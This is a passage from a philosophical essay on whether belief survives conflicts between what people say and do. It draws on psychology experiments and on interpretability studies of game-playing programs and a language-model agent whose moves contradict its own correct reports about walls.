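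At most, the shoppers didn't know what had caused their judgement, and Newell and Shanks doubt even that. They suggest that people looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it was no worse than the last. Since the pairs were identical, a shopper who followed this rule would choose the one on the far right. She would be correct to say she had compared them for quality, because position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day had unconsciously influenced her choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking survey confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

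This explanation works for only some of the shoppers. If everyone had followed the rule from left to right, all 52 would have chosen the far-right pair. The 31 who chose another pair must have used a different rule or looked at the pairs in a different order.

Shoppers don't always favour the right, either. Nakajima and colleagues describe an American study where supermarket customers took 71% of items from the middle two of four rows, and Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, in *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation*, got mixed results trying to repeat the stocking survey's finding. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that people often just take whatever is nearest the hand they are using. In an earlier experiment, they put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, which led people to pick up goods with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of their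 items from the right-most row, and those using their left took 63% from the left-most. Someone who picks an item this way may have no opinion about which is best, but that wouldn't explain why shoppers said one pair of stockings was better than the others.

Another experiment in the 1977 article is better evidence that people can be unaware of a cause of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words and later asked them to name a detergent. They expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such word pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said, for example, that their mother used Tide. About half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so some of these explanations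 may have been right. The other students had missed a cause but hadn't contradicted themselves.

### Stich's argument from separate systems

People might be bad at explaining their behaviour because one system produces the behaviour and another produces the explanation. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich asked what would happen to belief if that were so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

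1. Folk psychology assumes that the state that leads someone to say sincerely that p also leads her to act as if p.
2. Some research suggests that one system controls most of what people do and a largely independent system controls what they say.
3. If so, the states in one system guide action without producing assertions, and the states in the other produce assertions without guiding other action. Nothing plays the whole role of belief.
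4. So there are no beliefs.

Stich was describing what we should say if such a division turned out to exist, not claiming that psychologists had established it. In one experiment from this research, which Michael Storms and Nisbett published in 1970, the experimenters gave insomniacs a placebo and told some of them that it would make them alert and speed up their hearts. These people reported falling asleep faster than before, perhaps because they stopped worrying about their restlessness once they could blame it on the pill. When asked why they had slept better, they gave other reasons, such as an exam that had gone well.

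This is weak evidence for the second step. The insomniacs would surely have said that the pill made them alert, since the experimenters had just told them so. If that belief also helped them sleep, then a single belief affected both what they could say and how they slept, and they hadn't noticed its effect on their sleep. That effect is also in doubt, because Robert Kellogg and Robert Baron found the opposite when they repeated the experiment in 1975.

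If the states that guide speech were completely separate from those that guide action, it would also be hard to explain how people act on what they hear. A cook who learns that the salt is in the blue jar can both tell someone else and reach for the jar. In the two-step task, many players began to plan after an experimenter explained the rules. A habit might still control some actions without affecting speech, but plenty of other states would guide both.

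Even if the first three steps were right, the fourth would need another premise. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, distinguish several claims that eliminativists tend to conflate. Folk psychology might be seriously mistaken, and a mature science might have no use for beliefs, but the claim that beliefs don't exist goes further. When people learned that whales aren't fish, they concluded that they had been wrong about whales, but when they gave up the theory that certain women had magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches.

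Whether belief is more like whales or witches depends partly on how words refer to things. If "belief" refers only to what fits the folk description, and nothing fits it, there are no beliefs. If it refers to what people have been talking about all along, beliefs can exist even though people have described them badly. As Jenson reports, Stich himself argued in 1996 that whether eliminativism is true depends on which theory of reference is true, and that people's conflicting intuitions make this hard to settle.

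### Jenson's argument from disagreeing measurements

Jenson tries to avoid the question of reference by starting from how scientists decide what is real. He borrows an idea from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who called something robust if independent ways of detecting it agree. For example, a traveller in the desert who sees a shimmer on the horizon can check whether it is water by touching it.

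Jenson's main example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist, which some scientists still doubted in the early twentieth century. If molecules exist, a mole, which is a standard amount of any substance, should contain a definite number of them, known as Avogadro's number. Perrin compared thirteen ways of estimating this number, using phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in liquid, radioactive decay and the colour of the sky. All thirteen gave practically the same answer, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

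Jenson then argues in the other direction:

1. If something is real, independent and reliable ways of detecting it should generally agree.
2. If they disagree radically and nobody can explain why, the thing is "fragile", and we have reason to think it isn't real.
3. What people say and what they do are two independent and generally reliable ways of detecting belief.
4. They disagree radically about what people believe.
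5. So belief is fragile, and cognitive science should drop it.

He compares belief to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Wood left ashes that weighed less than the wood, as the theory predicted, but metals got heavier when they burned. He also relies on the experiments on contamination and implicit bias, where people's reactions seem to conflict with what they say. He would drop belief only from science and let people keep using the word in everyday life.

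### Testing the premises

Disagreement between measurements doesn't always show that what they measure is unreal. On a cold morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. We don't conclude that temperature is unreal, because we know that metal draws heat from the hand faster. Jenson allows for this by counting only disagreements that have no adequate explanation. But secrecy and overriding desires already explain many disagreements between speech and action.

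Behaviour is also a less direct measure of belief than Jenson's argument suggests, because it depends on desires too. When a woman's behaviour seems to contradict what she says, we may be wrong about what she wants.

Perrin's methods all estimated one number, whereas Jenson's two methods often measure different things. The shoppers answered one question about which stockings were best and another about why they had chosen them. The implicit bias test and its questionnaire don't measure the same thing either. Even if both detect beliefs indirectly, as Jenson thinks, the results of indirect measures can differ for more reasons. For example, a thermometer and an electricity bill may give different impressions of how warm a house is just because the family left a lot of lights on.

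It is also unclear how often speech and action conflict. Psychologists have little reason to publish an experiment in which someone says that the door is locked and then reaches for her key, so we can learn little from studies of conflict about how common it is. Nisbett and Wilson write that they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, but they add that they were bad at predicting which influences would matter. Jenson also points out that questionnaires and implicit tests conflict even over brands of cola and computer. But even a large number of these conflicts would be small compared with the thousands of things a person believes about where she lives, what day it is and how to get to work.

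A researcher could estimate how often people's actions conflict with what they say they believe by interrupting them at random times, asking what they believed about something they were about to do, and then watching what they did. If someone said that the milk was in the fridge and then went to the cupboard for it, that would count as a conflict. Conflicts would probably be rare overall but more common for questions about race or fear of contamination. That result would suggest that belief is a useful category that works badly in some areas.

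Jenson compares belief to personality traits, which also seemed to come and go with the situation. He cites Richard Shweder's observation that a child who is assertive at breakfast may not be the more assertive child in the playroom. But a single observation is a poor measure of a trait. If one day's assertiveness correlates at only 0.2 with another day's, and the same is true of every pair of days, then averages over 20 days should correlate at:

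(20 × 0.2) / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 0.83

Measures of belief that look unreliable on one occasion might likewise agree better when averaged over many. But averaging wouldn't remove a steady conflict. If Juliet always says that the races are equal and always marks black students down, more observations will only make the conflict clearer. Jenson's argument works best for people like her, but their existence doesn't show that nobody has ordinary beliefs.

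### Murphy's three options

Jenson would remove belief from science and leave it in everyday life. The philosopher Dominic Murphy, in a chapter called "Brains and Belief", sets out three ways in which folk psychology might relate to the sciences of the mind. According to Dewhurst (2018), reviewing *Explanation and Integration in Mind and Brain Science*, three questions distinguish them. The answers below follow from Dewhurst's account of where the three positions agree:

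| Position | Does folk psychology make empirical claims? | Is it true, or good at predicting and explaining? | Does it set the top level of scientific explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No | Yes | No |
| Elimination | Yes | No | No |

Someone who favours integration expects psychologists to start with beliefs and desires, and neuroscientists to find out how the brain produces them. A defender of autonomy thinks that "she smokes because it relaxes her" can be a good explanation whatever brain scans show. An eliminativist thinks that such explanations are wrong about what is in the brain.

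Murphy regards integration as the dominant view but thinks its success depends on whether folk concepts can survive revision in light of neuroscience. Dewhurst quotes him as writing that neurological evidence "threatens to dissolve our existing concepts and introduce new ones". The more the new concepts differ from the old ones, the more integration looks like elimination.

The stored value that makes an overtrained rat press a lever is a concept that doesn't fit the old categories of belief and desire. It works partly like a prediction and partly like a desire, so an integrationist who tried to find a belief and a desire behind each press would fail. If neuroscientists found that such values controlled most of what people do, integrationists would have little left to preserve. So far, the evidence from people is much more favourable to belief, because people also plan, and explanations change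 how they plan.

Autonomy would protect folk psychology from such findings. But Heyes and Dickinson used beliefs and desires to predict what a rat would do when its food lost its value, and it is hard to see how their experiments could have counted for or against folk psychology if it made no empirical claims. Autonomy is more attractive outside the laboratory. A court, for example, may need to decide whether someone knew that a gun was loaded, and it can't wait for neuroscientists to agree on what knowledge is. Dewhurst reports that Murphy thinks the real importance of elimination may be ethical or political, because a science that describes people too differently from folk psychology could make us lose our understanding of what matters to them.

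### Dropping a category or dividing it

If one category covers several different things, scientists can divide it without denying that the things exist. Frankish expects them to do this with belief, as they did with memory. Some of the evidence for dividing memory came from Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953 but could still learn skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised.

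Jenson thinks psychologists probably should have dropped the word "memory". He relies on Edouard Machery's test of whether a general category supports generalisations of its own. If many facts are true of working memory or of episodic memory, but almost none are true of memory in general, then the general category isn't scientifically useful. Jenson's other example is "tree". No biological group contains all trees and nothing else, so botanists who study how plants are related use other categories.

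Both examples are weaker than they look, because a category that is useless for one science can be valuable for another. Spaced practice helps people learn both word lists and physical skills, so a useful generalisation can cover more than one kind of memory. Ecologists often talk about trees, because tall woody plants shade the ground and hold carbon whatever their ancestry. Economists can likewise use belief to explain why people sell shares, even if it doesn't help to explain why a dopamine neuron fires.

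Jenson's proposed replacements also retain much of what he wants to remove. He describes three states from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's work. A detection system links one cue to one response, as when a bacterium follows a chemical. A robust tracking system uses several cues but still leads to a particular response. A decoupled representation tracks some feature of the world without being tied to any particular behaviour, so an animal can use it for many purposes.

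A decoupled representation that the salt is in the blue jar can guide a cook's actions, help her answer a question and lead her to infer that the red jar holds something else. That is nearly everything we want from a belief. Sterelny is willing to call such states beliefs, but Jenson thinks he shouldn't, because the other two kinds of state also guide behaviour. But few people would hesitate to call the cook's state a belief just because a thermostat also guides behaviour. The dispute seems to be mostly about how to use the word "belief".

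### How Frankish and Carruthers divide belief

Frankish divides belief differently from Sterelny, by asking what happens when someone consciously makes up her mind. On his view, a conscious belief is a policy of using a claim as a premise in conscious reasoning. A detective who decides the butler is lying will reason on that basis, even if her hunches about him vary from hour to hour. She keeps to the policy because she has a basic-level belief that she has adopted it and a basic-level desire to stick to it.

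Peter Carruthers draws a similar line but gives conscious thought a smaller role. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that there are no conscious judgements. When the detective says to herself, "The butler is lying", she hears a sentence in her imagination. The sentence can affect what she does, but only if she unconsciously treats it as a commitment and wants to keep her commitments. The states that directly guide her reasoning and action are all unconscious, and she learns about them by interpreting herself, much as she interprets other people.

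Both accounts can explain a gap between speech and action without the separate systems in Stich's argument, one store of beliefs for talking and another for acting. A smoker might adopt the policy of treating "I must not smoke" as settled, and say so sincerely, while her desire to keep to the policy is weaker than her craving. Her conscious commitment normally influences action through the same basic states that the craving affects.

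Frankish could say that a shopper in the stocking survey who explained her choice by the texture had adopted a new premise, which she might use when she next bought stockings. Carruthers would instead say she had interpreted her own choice. She knew she had been looking at stockings and had picked a pair, so she supposed, as an onlooker might, that something about the stockings had attracted her.

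If people understand themselves only by interpretation, we might expect observers to explain people's behaviour as well as the people themselves do. Nisbett and Wilson thought observers generally could, but Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people explained their own responses better than observers did. Carruthers can reply that people have more evidence about themselves, including their inner speech and their memories of earlier choices. To test this, an experimenter could have shoppers think aloud while choosing and let observers listen. If the observers still did worse, the shoppers would seem to know something about their choices that they hadn't put into words.

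## Game-playing programs that value the same move in two ways

Some chess programs with published procedures score the same move twice and get different answers. We know where both scores come from and which one prevails, whereas Frankish and Carruthers had to infer what lies behind a person's choices. We can therefore ask what we would add by calling the two scores contradictory beliefs.

### AlphaZero's two scores

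AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 and 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its two parts. One is a neural network, trained on its past games, that takes in a position and immediately gives a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The other is a search that tries out sequences of moves using rules the programmers supplied.

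The search runs many simulations, 800 for each move during training. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined. The network estimates the result there, and the search adds this estimate to its average for every move along the way. AlphaZero inherited its formula for the score from an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero:

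score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, and n is the number of those simulations. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the total number of simulations across all the moves in that position, and c is a constant. The program tries a move with a high P early, but P matters less as n grows.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A player can make a quiet rook move, to which the network gives a probability of 0.9, or sacrifice the queen, to which it gives 0.1. Suppose that c is 1, that every simulation through the rook move returns 0.1, and that every simulation through the sacrifice returns 0.6. An untried move has a Q of 0. The first 12 simulations all go through the rook move, after which the scores are:

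rook move = 0.1 + 0.9 × √12 / 13 = 0.34
sacrifice = 0 + 0.1 × √12 / 1 = 0.35

The next simulation tries the sacrifice and returns 0.6, which raises the sacrifice's score to 0.78. By the end, about 750 of the 800 simulations have tried the sacrifice. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most simulations, so it sacrifices the queen, although its network favoured the rook move by nine to one.

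In training, AlphaZero also adjusts the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the simulations, so the network's probability for the sacrifice would move from 0.1 towards 0.94. Suppose it reaches 0.94, and a programmer then changes the rules so that the checkmate at the end of the sacrifice counts as a loss. Simulations that reach the checkmate will return −1 at once, but the network will go on giving the sacrifice 0.94 until it has trained on new games. In this respect the network resembles the overtrained rat's model-free system, and the search resembles its model-based one. But AlphaZero's two parts depend heavily on each other, since the search uses the network's estimates whenever a simulation stops before the end of a game, and the network learns its probabilities from the search.

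### Learning from actions not taken

Many poker programs learn from what they would have earned by acting differently, as people in the investment game seemed to learn from fictive errors. The simplest version is regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. *CFR-p* (2023) defines the regret for an action as the fictive error for not having taken it, with the other players' choices held fixed. The program then picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets.

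Suppose a program plays rock, its opponent plays paper, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The program loses and scores −1. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the program chooses moves in proportion to their regrets, so it plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds. If it plays scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. Adding these to the old regrets gives 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the program next plays them with probabilities one sixth, one half and one third.

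Poker is harder because players can't see each other's cards. Counterfactual regret minimisation therefore keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can distinguish, based on her own cards and the bets so far. It calculates what each action would earn if the player had tried to reach that situation, and weights the result by how likely chance and the opponent were to lead there.

Consider a game with only an ace, a king and a queen. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and the higher card wins. The program holds the king, and its opponent bets another chip. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins or loses 2. If the opponent always bets with the ace and bluffs with the queen half the time, the two cases have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4:

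value of calling = 1/2 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −0.5
value of folding = (1/2 + 1/4) × (−1) = −0.75

If the program has been calling half the time, its present strategy is worth −0.625. Calling has a regret of 0.125 and folding has a regret of −0.125, so with no earlier regrets, the program will call next time. If the opponent bluffed with only a third of its queens, both actions would be worth −2/3 and both regrets would be zero. The opponent is usually a copy of the program that is also adjusting, so both strategies keep shifting. But as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the average strategy over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) applied the method to multiplayer poker.

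The regrets don't conflict with anything else the program stores. It lost 1 by playing rock and would have won 1 by playing scissors, and both statements are true. The regrets also directly determine what the program does next, so there is no gap like the one Chiu and colleagues reported in smokers. AlphaZero is the better candidate for contradictory beliefs.

### What calling them beliefs would add

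If we say that AlphaZero believes only that the sacrifice is best, because it plays that move, we leave out something that helps to predict what it does. With only 12 simulations it would play the rook move, which an observer who knew only its choices in long games wouldn't expect. Dennett, who accepts that a good enough chess program has beliefs, could still defend this description, because an opponent who assumes that AlphaZero thinks the sacrifice wins will prepare for the right threats. The network's 0.9 for the rook move would then be a first guess that the search corrects, as when someone guesses the answer to a sum before working it out.

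We can make that prediction if we instead give each part its own belief. Elga and Rayo's access table could have one row for AlphaZero with plenty of time and another for AlphaZero with almost none. But the network's 0.9 is a poor candidate for a belief that the rook move is better. Training makes the network's probabilities match the search's distribution of simulations, so 0.9 is closer to a mistaken forecast of what the search will prefer, whereas the search's averages are about the game.

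The network's estimate of the result is a better candidate. In another position, the network might rate a sacrifice at −0.5 because the queen is gone, while the search's average comes out at 0.6. These estimates are incompatible answers to the same question, which is part of what fractionation requires. But the search's average includes the network's −0.5 as one result among hundreds, and AlphaZero acts on the average, so it seems to have a single estimate that improves with more evidence.

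A third option is to say that neither part has beliefs, since the design explains everything. This fails as a general argument, because a complete account of someone's neurons might explain everything she does, and we wouldn't conclude that she has no beliefs. Knowing AlphaZero's design also doesn't let anyone work out its next move by hand. But the argument is convincing about the conflict itself. We know from the formula why AlphaZero tries the rook move first and how many simulations it needs before it switches, so adding that it has contradictory beliefs doesn't help us predict anything more. Ascribing beliefs to the whole program can still help someone playing against it.

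### Butlin on which programs are agents

If beliefs are supposed to explain actions, it matters whether these programs act at all. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks which machines are agents in a minimal sense, starting from Fred Dretske's account of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and because of this correlation, learning connects the state to pecking. Dretske would say that the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it, and that its pecking is an action.

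Butlin objects that this standard is too low. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs by comparing its answers with the correct ones, would meet it too. Some pattern of activity in AlexNet goes with pictures of pandas, and learning has connected that pattern to the label "panda". But AlexNet's label has no effect on which picture comes next, and it isn't pursuing any goal. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

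1. It produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

Model-free and model-based learners can both qualify, because both learn to choose actions for the later rewards those actions make possible. Planning with a model that a programmer supplied isn't enough, because it involves no learning. Neither is learning which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation the learner faces next.

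By this standard, AlphaZero as a whole looks like an agent, since it learned from games in which each move affected the positions that followed. Its search would not be an agent by itself, because it plans with rules that the programmers supplied. Anyone who thinks that only agents have beliefs therefore has a reason not to attribute separate beliefs to each part. The rock-paper-scissors program is like the slot-machine player, since every round starts from the same situation.

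On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history as well as its present behaviour. If engineers trained a second network to copy AlphaZero's moves from a list of correct answers, it would not be an agent, however well it copied them. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* instead recommends calling a trained network agentic only after finding that it plans internally. Butlin objects that views of this kind have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Neither does much reasoning before producing an output, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

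Butlin's criterion may be better for agency, but we can't use it to determine whether a system has the stored representations that representationalists require for belief. Researchers have to look inside the network to find those.

### Plans inside a single network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

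The researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, an early route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

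The researchers tested whether these plans controlled the network's moves by building puzzles with a short and a long route to the boxes. The network normally took the short route. When they altered its activity to represent the long route, it solved the puzzle by that route up to 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of a similar size to the same layer. For alterations to the planned route of a box, the highest rate was 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random alterations.

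*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network makes its plans. The network stores them in channels that each stand for a direction, so high activity at a square means that a box there will go that way. The connections between channels encode how each move changes a box's position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and removes the last few steps. Erasing what the 59 route-storing channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

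"Model-free" therefore describes how this network learned, not what it learned to do. Its plans are much more like beliefs than the rat's stored value is, because they represent what will happen to particular boxes and the network uses them to choose its moves. It might also meet Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, since Bush and colleagues show it planning in puzzles where walls appear and disappear. It would probably fail their desire criterion, because it sees only the board and so, after training, can't detect that putting a box on a target no longer has any value. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language models also plan in a limited way, within a single line of text.

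### A winning move that the network doesn't play

Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero's design, which combines a neural network with a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported that the network itself looks ahead before the search begins. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

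This look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. The network processes a position in 15 layers. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if the layers after a given point contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles the network solved, so such failures are not rare. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the winning moves. They concluded that this preference had overridden the look-ahead.

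There is some reason for caution, because the middle layers play badly. They rate about 1,030 on the Elo scale of playing strength, compared with 2,268 for the full network. A layer that favoured checks would find many of these moves by luck, since 76.9% of them are checks. Steering the network towards aggressive play would also produce some sacrifices, whatever had caused its earlier failures. However, Sandmann and colleagues found that the squares involved in later winning moves affected the output much as they did in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the failures, the winning move stayed ahead until the last stage of processing.

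In AlphaZero, a programmer can point to the line of code that combines the two scores. In Leela's network, the look-ahead and the preference for safety came from the same training and share the same layers, so researchers have to run experiments to find any boundary between them. That makes it harder to say that each part has its own belief.

The network's estimates of the result suggest an override instead. Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen, and in 97.0% of the failures it rated the position after the winning move higher. There is little sign of a second estimate that the sacrifice loses.

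These ratings are also the closest thing in any of these programs to a statement that conflicts with an action, but they aren't reports. The network rates every position it receives, and the researchers had to supply the two later positions to get the comparison. The smoker can volunteer that smoking will harm her, keep it to herself, or lie about it, but Leela and AlphaZero can't do any of this with their ratings. They therefore have no equivalent of what people say in the conflict between what people say and what they do.

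## A language-model agent that walks into walls it can correctly report

Unlike AlphaZero and Leela, a language model can answer questions about its situation in words. Engineers call it an agent when a program carries out what it writes as actions, and those actions may conflict with its answers. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for such conflicts in an agent that moves around a small grid. In three of the failures they examined, the agent chose to walk into a wall, although the same model correctly reported the wall when they asked about it separately.

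### The grid and the measurements

The grid has nine rows and nine columns, and the agent can stand on 39 of the cells. It has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. On each turn it chooses left, right, up or down, and if a wall or the locked door is in the way, it stays where it is.

The agent runs on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI. On each turn, the model receives the whole grid as text, along with whether it has the key. It writes out some reasoning, then names a direction. It receives no record of its earlier moves, so nothing in its input shows that it has just hit a wall. The team collected 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a direction at each step without reasoning first.

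They estimated the model's beliefs partly by training probes on its internal activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network. The probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they combined these predictions into a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the game. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether the cell directly to its left was a wall. They also estimated how much the model valued each state by working backwards from the moves it chose. If an agent usually moves towards the key, this method gives higher values to cells near the key.

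On states the probes hadn't trained on, the position probe picked the exact cell 35% of the time before the agent reasoned, compared with under 3% for guessing. Its pick was within one step of the right cell 96% of the time. After the agent reasoned, these figures fell to 13% and 61%.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The grid shows an open door with its own symbol, so a probe might detect the door from traces of that symbol even if the door doesn't affect the model's choice. The model may also have information that a probe fails to detect. These probes read activity from only three tokens, which, after reasoning, come at the end of a discussion about where to move. The model can still access the grid in its prompt, so the drop in accuracy doesn't mean that it had lost the information about its position.

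### The belief-action gap

The belief-action gap, R, is the expected value an agent loses by its action, compared with the best action given its estimated beliefs and values. In symbols:

R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the action the agent took and a′ is any action it could have taken. T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and g is the value of that state. E is an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by their probabilities.

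Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is in cell X and a 30% chance that it is in cell Y, and that only two moves are worth considering:

| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 4 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Right | 2 | 8 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 |

If the agent goes right, R is 8.2 − 3.8 = 4.4. If it goes up, R is zero, even if it is really in Y and should have gone right. R therefore measures whether an action fits the agent's estimated belief, even when that belief is false.

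Okcu and colleagues also calculated how much the agent would gain by learning its exact state before it moved. In this example, it would go up in X and right in Y, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. That is 1.2 more than the expected value of going up without knowing its state.

Across all 3,194 decisions, the average R was 0.467 when the model chose without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, the decoded beliefs became less certain, and the value of knowing the exact state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without sharpening the estimate of the state.

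But R can also fall just because the decoded belief becomes less certain. Suppose the probabilities for X and Y change to 50% each and the agent still goes right. Up is now worth 7 and right is worth 5, so R falls from 4.4 to 2, while the value of knowing the exact cell rises from 1.2 to 2. The results have the same pattern, yet in this example the agent's move and values haven't changed. Some of the reported improvement may come from less precise probe readings. The team also separately analyzed the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, but the decoded beliefs became less certain in those too. It would be better to score both sets of actions using the same beliefs and values.

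The estimated values are another weak point. On new states, they predicted only 29% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45% after reasoning, while guessing among four directions would get about 25%. If the values are wrong, an action that fits the agent's goals can look inconsistent with its beliefs. In a separate test with a four-room grid, the same method predicted 45% of the agent's moves, but 96% when the team trained it on the best moves instead. The model's activity thus seems to contain much of the information needed to choose well, although its moves often don't reflect it.

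### What the model reported about the walls

The three wall cases don't depend on R. They come from a close look at 13 decisions, nine of which were failures. The team gave the model the same grid again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning, and asked about the neighbouring cells. The model correctly said in all three cases that the direction it had chosen was blocked. It answered 94% of the questions about walls correctly across 33 states chosen to study failures. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

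The model answered each question in a separate run, so it may not have used the information about the wall when it chose its move. A question about a wall directs the model to the relevant part of the grid, much as a question about power cuts would have reminded Egan's friend that the computer upstairs wouldn't start. Okcu and colleagues therefore left the answers out of their calculation of R.

There may not be a single agent whose answer and action conflict. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the view that each session with a language model produces a different agent with its own beliefs. On that view, one agent reported the wall and another walked into it. But the two runs used the same model and the same grid, so the agent that walked into the wall would presumably have given the same answer if asked. Similarly, even when Lewis was at home in bed, he was disposed to point one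 way on the street and another on the train.

The team also stopped the model's reasoning at many points during 46 decisions, each time asking which move it would make and six questions about its present state. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

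Changes in these reported beliefs therefore explain few of the changes in the preferred move. But the six questions covered only the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door. The agent could have answered them all correctly while wrongly thinking that a corridor further away led to the goal. That mistake could explain a detour but not a step into a wall.

Adding the agent's reports to a statistical model improved its predictions of when the agent would soon abandon a best move. This suggests that whatever produced the reports wasn't completely separate from whatever produced the moves.

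### Changing the reasoning and changing the activity

Okcu and colleagues tested what influences the agent's choice by combining the grid from one decision with reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of that reasoning they used. It gave the move it had originally chosen for the grid an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

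The team could produce a similar effect by inserting a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that choice if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference only about 10% of the time.

This shows that the written reasoning affects the move, but not whether it changes the model's beliefs or only its decision. Borrowed reasoning may describe a different position as well as recommend a different move, so the model might follow it because it has accepted a false description of where it is, or because it has accepted the recommendation without checking the grid.

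Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. The team could predict fairly well how decisively the model favoured one move from its activity at the last few tokens of reasoning. But when they added a pattern associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move only 3.6% of the time, the same rate as for a random pattern. Replacing all the activity at those tokens in the most effective layer redirected the model 20.8% of the time.

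In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing a represented route reliably changed what the network did. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Okcu and colleagues edited activity associated with choosing a move, not activity that represented the agent's position or the walls. To test whether the decoded beliefs guide the agent, a researcher would need to change the represented position and see whether the agent chose a move suited to the new one. If it didn't, the model might still store the information it uses somewhere else.

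### Stating a rule and breaking it

In the grid, the model's correct answer and its bad move came from separate runs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a conflict within a single response. They had Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, press buttons that paid out different random rewards. They told it to follow a standard rule for balancing familiar options against untried ones:

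score = average reward so far + √(2 × ln(t) / n)

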